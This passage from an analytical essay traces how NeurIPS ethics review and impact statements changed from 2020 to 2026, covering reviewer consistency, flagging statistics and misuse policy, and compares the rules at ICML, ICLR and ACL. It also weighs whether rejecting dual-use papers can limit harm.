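In February 2021, Prunkl and colleagues set out what could go wrong with impact statements and how conferences might prevent it. They shared Grosse's worry about trivialisation. They suggested that asking computer scientists for a paragraph on social consequences could be as inappropriate as asking ethicists for one on whether a definition of fairness is computationally feasible. They also warned that poor statements could give readers a false sense of security, that authors who found the task pointless might turn against responsible research in general, and that researchers might divide along political lines, as some had done in December.

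Prunkl and colleagues attributed part of the trouble to secrecy about procedure. When researchers believe that prejudice or political opinion has influenced a decision, they resist the process, whether or not they are right. Prunkl and colleagues therefore wanted conferences to explain the purpose of the statements, how reviewers assess them and how they affect acceptance. They also asked for established benchmarks, because even institutional review boards, which have a much narrower task, often reach different verdicts on similar proposals.

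Authors most wanted better guidance. In the survey by Abuhamad and Rheault, 92% said that examples of statements would have helped. Prunkl and colleagues also recommended examples, along with training and a pool of ethics experts whom authors could consult. They warned that very prescriptive instructions would produce boilerplate. Expert advice could help more than a form, particularly if authors sought it while they could still choose another dataset.

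Prunkl and colleagues' proposals on incentives included prizes for good statements and, possibly, making an unsatisfactory statement grounds for rejection. Rejecting papers on those grounds would end NeurIPS's 2020 promise not to do so. It would also give authors a reason to discuss the risks that reviewers already expect, but not the ones that only the authors know about. Prunkl and colleagues recognised that researchers and their employers may fear legal or political trouble if they reveal certain risks. They urged the field to look for ways to reduce these dangers, but had no specific solution.

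## What NeurIPS and other conferences did next

In 2021 NeurIPS changed both measures it had introduced the year before. It replaced the compulsory broader impact statement with a checklist and began sending flagged papers to ethics reviewers regardless of their chances of acceptance. Bengio and colleagues wrote that ethics reviews were "meant to be educational, not prohibitive".

The checklist has questions on reproducibility, transparency, research ethics and societal impact. The current *Main Track Handbook* (NeurIPS, 2026) allows authors to discuss possible harms anywhere in the paper, but the discussion must fit within the page limit, whereas the 2020 statement had no limit. A paragraph on misuse in the main text can now take space from the results, which gives authors another reason to keep it short.

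For 2021 the chairs recruited 105 ethics reviewers, up from 22, and assigned two to each flagged paper. The ethics reviewers joined the paper's committee and could discuss their concerns with the authors before the decision.

Technical reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions. They could select several kinds of concern, and the most common were inappropriate applications and impact (52 papers) and privacy and security (51). Generators of realistic text, faces and voices came up regularly because people could use them to spread misinformation. In many cases the ethics reviewers only asked the authors to discuss the problem. The chairs accepted eight papers on condition that the authors made specified changes, and all eight acceptances became final.

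The chairs rejected one main-track paper on ethical grounds because the authors could not realistically have made the required changes before the camera-ready deadline. The chairs did not say what the ethical concern was. In the Datasets and Benchmarks track, a separate program for new data and tests, NeurIPS also rejected one of ten flagged papers, partly for ethical reasons.

NeurIPS accepted 16% of flagged papers, compared with 25.6% of all submissions. The flags may not have caused the difference, since some technical reviewers had flagged papers simply because they didn't like them.

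### How consistently reviewers flagged papers

In 2021 the program chairs also sent 882 submissions to two independent committees to find out how consistent reviewing was. One committee flagged 23 of these papers and the other flagged 22, but both committees flagged only three of the same papers.

If one committee had flagged 23 of the 882 papers at random and the other 22, the expected overlap would have been 23 × 22 ÷ 882, or about 0.6 of a paper. Chance alone would produce an overlap of three or more about once in fifty tries, so the reviewers were probably responding to something in the papers. But agreement was still low. Of the 42 papers that at least one committee flagged, only three were flagged by both. An author with a flagged paper could fairly say that a different committee would probably have let it through.

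The 2020 ethics review also depended on reviewers' flags. Nobody ran a duplicate review that year, but if flagging was as inconsistent as in 2021, other reviewers might have sent a largely different set of thirteen papers to ethics review.

Reviewers also missed papers they should have flagged. Late in the 2021 process, the program chairs searched the submissions for the names of withdrawn datasets and for work on surveillance or on generating faces and voices. They found several problems that no reviewer had raised.

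The ethics reviewers agreed with one another more often than the technical reviewers did, although the comparison is loose because the ethics reviewers saw only papers that someone had already flagged. Bengio and colleagues' percentages imply that, where two ethics reviewers read a paper, both saw an ethical issue in about 39% of cases, neither did in about 35%, and they split over the remaining 26%. They therefore agreed on about three papers in four, well above the half expected by chance. They disagreed more often, in about 35% of cases, over whether the authors had adequately acknowledged the issue. The usual remedy was a better discussion in the paper, so this disagreement could determine what authors had to do.

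### From 2022 to 2026

The 2022 ethics chairs kept the educational aim and had similar trouble with flags. *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) reported 419 flagged papers in the main track. Reviewers had not named a type of concern for 115 of them, so the chairs checked those by hand and found no apparent ethical issue in 103.

The Datasets and Benchmarks track had fewer flags but a higher rate. Of its 81 flagged papers, 31 had confirmed ethical issues. The chairs classed two as minor and 25 as serious, and considered four severe enough to recommend rejection or conditional acceptance. They left the final decisions to the track's own chairs and did not report the outcome. The issues included consent, privacy, biometrics and data scraped from the web.

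Even after the four rejections of 2020, it was evidently not clear to everyone whether ethical issues alone could justify rejecting a technically sound paper. Someone asked about this during the 2022 review on OpenReview, the website NeurIPS uses for reviewing.

In April 2023 NeurIPS adopted a Code of Ethics. Its *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers* (2023) allowed the conference, in rare situations, to reject submissions that had "grossly violated" its ethical principles. NeurIPS (2023) later reported that the year's flags included 53 main-track papers that reviewers thought had not complied with the new code. It reported no rejections.

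The table gives main-track figures for the years with published counts. The 2022 figure for flagged papers comes from the 2023 report. The 2023 chairs labelled it preliminary, and it is lower than Luccioni and colleagues' figure of 419.

| Year | Ethics reviewers, all tracks | Main-track submissions | Flagged papers | Reported rejections on ethical grounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 105 | 9,122 | 265 (2.9%) | 1 |
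| 2022 | 128 | 10,411 | 362 (3.5%) | Not stated |
| 2023 | 396 | 12,345 | 395 (3.2%) | Not stated |
| 2025 | 641 | 21,575 | Not stated | Not stated |

In the Datasets and Benchmarks track, the share of flagged papers fell from 25% in 2022 to 11% in 2023, while submissions more than doubled. The 2023 chairs saw this as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. It could also mean that reviewers had become less watchful, or that the new submissions were on safer subjects.

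Published results of ethics review are scarce after 2023. NeurIPS (2025) lists 641 ethics reviewers in its fact sheet for that year but does not give the number of papers they reviewed, and NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) does not cover ethics review. The number of ethics reviewers grew 29-fold from 2020 to 2025, while submissions slightly more than doubled.

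Under NeurIPS's *2024 Ethics Reviewers Guidelines* (2024), an ethics reviewer confirms or rejects the flagged concern, judges whether the authors have done enough about it and suggests further precautions. A paper "does not need to completely resolve the ethical risk". In its call for ethics reviewers in May 2026, NeurIPS (2026) described the process as neither disciplinary nor punitive and reserved rejection for rare, gross violations. It added that after past rejections of this kind, the authors had received guidance and an invitation to revise and resubmit.

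Ethics reviewers still only advise, and the 2026 handbook keeps the program chairs' power to reject papers in extreme cases. For violations of the code, NeurIPS may also withdraw a published paper and inform the authors' institutions.

Technical reviewers have also gained some influence over ethical questions. In 2020 they had to keep an ethics flag separate from a paper's score. The 2026 form lists "unaddressed ethical considerations" as an example of a reason to give the lowest score, and a paper must have none to earn either of the top two scores. A few low scores can lead to a paper's rejection without any formal decision on its ethics, and a count like the one for 2020 would not include such a rejection.

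### ICML, ICLR and ACL

Other conferences have similar rules. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), whose conferences on language technology include NAACL, has an ethics committee that sorts flagged papers before sending any to a full review. According to ACL's *2024Q3 Reports* (2024), reviewers flagged 391 papers, and the committee's chairs decided that 75 needed a full review. The reviews found no issue in one paper, minor issues in 24 and major ones in 27, and the committee recommended rejecting four. Many of the flags were mistaken here too. According to ACL Rolling Review's *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines*, reviewers flag many papers only because a section is missing or the checklist is incomplete.

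The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) adapted its rules from the NeurIPS code but made them milder on dual-use research. NeurIPS refuses work whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal, whereas ICML's *Research Ethics* requires a paper on weapons to include a thoughtful discussion of the risks. Authors at ICML also don't have to deal comprehensively with the risks of "general-purpose methods being applied in unforeseeable or speculative ways". A theorist would therefore not have to discuss whether a new optimisation method might one day improve a missile, but the developers of a text generator would still have to discuss fake comments, which are a foreseeable use. ICML (2026) also lists unaddressed ethical considerations on its review form as a possible reason for the lowest score.

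The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) has the broadest formal power to refuse work on ethical grounds. In its code of ethics, which it last reviewed in August 2020, ICLR reserves the right to refuse "at any point" any work that violates the code. The code's principles are general. For example, researchers who intentionally build harm into a system must make sure that the harm is ethically justified.

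Program chairs have recently rejected many papers for misconduct in writing and reviewing. ICLR (2026) treated undisclosed use of language models as a breach of its code of ethics and rejected every paper in which the chairs confirmed references to publications that did not exist. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) report in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that ICML rejected 497 papers, about 2% of its submissions, because reviewers linked to them had broken the rules on using language models.

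Conferences are clearly willing to refuse papers for reasons other than scientific quality, but these were breaches that chairs could verify, for example by looking up a reference and finding that the article doesn't exist. Chairs can't check a prediction about how people will use a voice-cloning method in the same way.

### What the rules say about misuse

NeurIPS now gives authors much more instruction on misuse than it did in 2020. Most of it concerns what they should consider, disclose or do before publication:

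- Authors should consider whether people could foreseeably use their technology to injure or kill, including by misusing it. They should also disclose whether it could help with fraud, harassment or the impersonation of public figures.
- If a paper presents a new way to attack machine learning systems, reviewers should expect it to include defences or other precautions, as is usual in computer security.
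- Authors who expose a security flaw should follow the disclosure procedures of the system's owner. In 2021 the chairs had seen papers on attacks against systems in public use whose authors had not properly informed the organisation concerned.
- Models with a high risk of misuse or dual use should come with safeguards, such as a code of conduct that users must accept before they get access. Researchers should also control the distribution of sensitive data, such as biometric records, more tightly.

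The last rule is in tension with another part of the code, under which authors should give outsiders the information they need to examine a model, including its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). Researchers could reconcile the two by giving full access only to people they have vetted, since a code of conduct that anyone can accept with a click won't deter a fraudster.

Outright bans are rarer. Besides the rule on weapons, NeurIPS prohibits circulating research that "builds upon or facilitates illegal activity". Read literally, this would cover much dual-use research, since voice-cloning methods facilitate fraud and papers on breaking into systems facilitate break-ins. NeurIPS almost certainly doesn't intend that, because it also tells authors how to publish attacks responsibly.

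The 2023 reviewer guidelines address whether to publish or refuse a paper. If a harmful application is incidental to the paper's contribution, the authors should replace it, for example by testing a classifier on bird species instead of ethnic groups, but still mention the possible misuse. The paper then encourages a better use, though the method will work on ethnic groups as well as it did before. If the contribution and the questionable application are inseparable, as with a method that reconstructs a person's face from a recording of their speech, reviewers should ask "whether the scientific merits really outweigh the potential ethical harms". This is closer to a test for dual-use research than anything in the 2020 call, but reviewers still have to estimate the merits and harms themselves.

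NeurIPS has rejected papers on ethical grounds, but none of its retrospectives from 2021 to 2023 attributes a rejection to what other people might do with the results. The one main-track rejection of 2021 was due to a deadline, and the reports for 2022 and 2023 don't record any final rejections on ethical grounds. Rejections over possible misuse may still have occurred. NeurIPS doesn't publish the reviews of a rejected paper unless its authors agree, and authors have little reason to publicize that reviewers thought their work dangerous.

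The invitation to revise and resubmit suggests that most of the objections could be addressed, for example by obtaining consent or switching to another dataset. It would make much less sense if the result itself were too dangerous to publish. Luccioni and colleagues also preferred norms that educate researchers about dual uses to penalties for "technically relevant and important research". The NeurIPS record is therefore a precedent for rejecting sound work on ethical grounds, but a weak one for rejecting it because of possible misuse.

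### Refusing a finished paper

Rejecting a paper can do little to keep a dangerous result from spreading. In 2026 the main ethics review period began on 6 July, when the research was already finished, and NeurIPS lets authors post preprints before and during the review. Afterwards, authors have two weeks to opt to make their rejected papers public on OpenReview, the website NeurIPS uses for reviewing, under their own names and marked as rejected. The handbook has no exception for papers that the chairs reject on ethical grounds, so a method that NeurIPS refused as too dangerous could still appear there.

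Even suppressing a paper may only delay a misuse until another group publishes something similar, because research often affects the world through the combined progress of many papers, as the 2023 guidelines acknowledge.

The better argument for refusing papers is that it could change what researchers do next. A doctoral student who needs a NeurIPS publication will hesitate to start a project that the conference is known to turn away. The rule on withdrawn datasets can have this effect because NeurIPS publishes a list of them, which authors can check before they start and chairs can use to search submissions. There is no such list for misuse, so a student would have to guess how reviewers will weigh the benefits against the harm.

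Some evidence suggests that the ethics review influenced other institutions. Luccioni and colleagues report that Microsoft, DeepMind and Stanford started internal ethics reviews and cited the NeurIPS process as an impetus. Such reviews can stop or redirect a project before the work begins, which a conference cannot do. ICML and TMLR, a machine learning journal, adapted their ethics guidelines from those of NeurIPS. But Luccioni and colleagues were chairs describing the success of their own process, and other institutions may have copied it because it gave useful advice. It's hard to credit the four rejections with much of this influence, or with deterring anyone from a particular kind of work, because nobody outside knew why the papers were rejected.

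For much dual-use research, conditional acceptance probably gives a conference more influence than rejection. While the authors still hope to publish there, the chairs can require them to warn the owner of a vulnerable system, add a defence or restrict access to a model. Once the chairs reject the paper, the authors have no obligation to the conference and can post everything. Conditions don't help if the authors have already released the model, and they can't fix a paper whose main result is dangerous. A conference can refuse to endorse such a paper, but it can't keep the result from the public.
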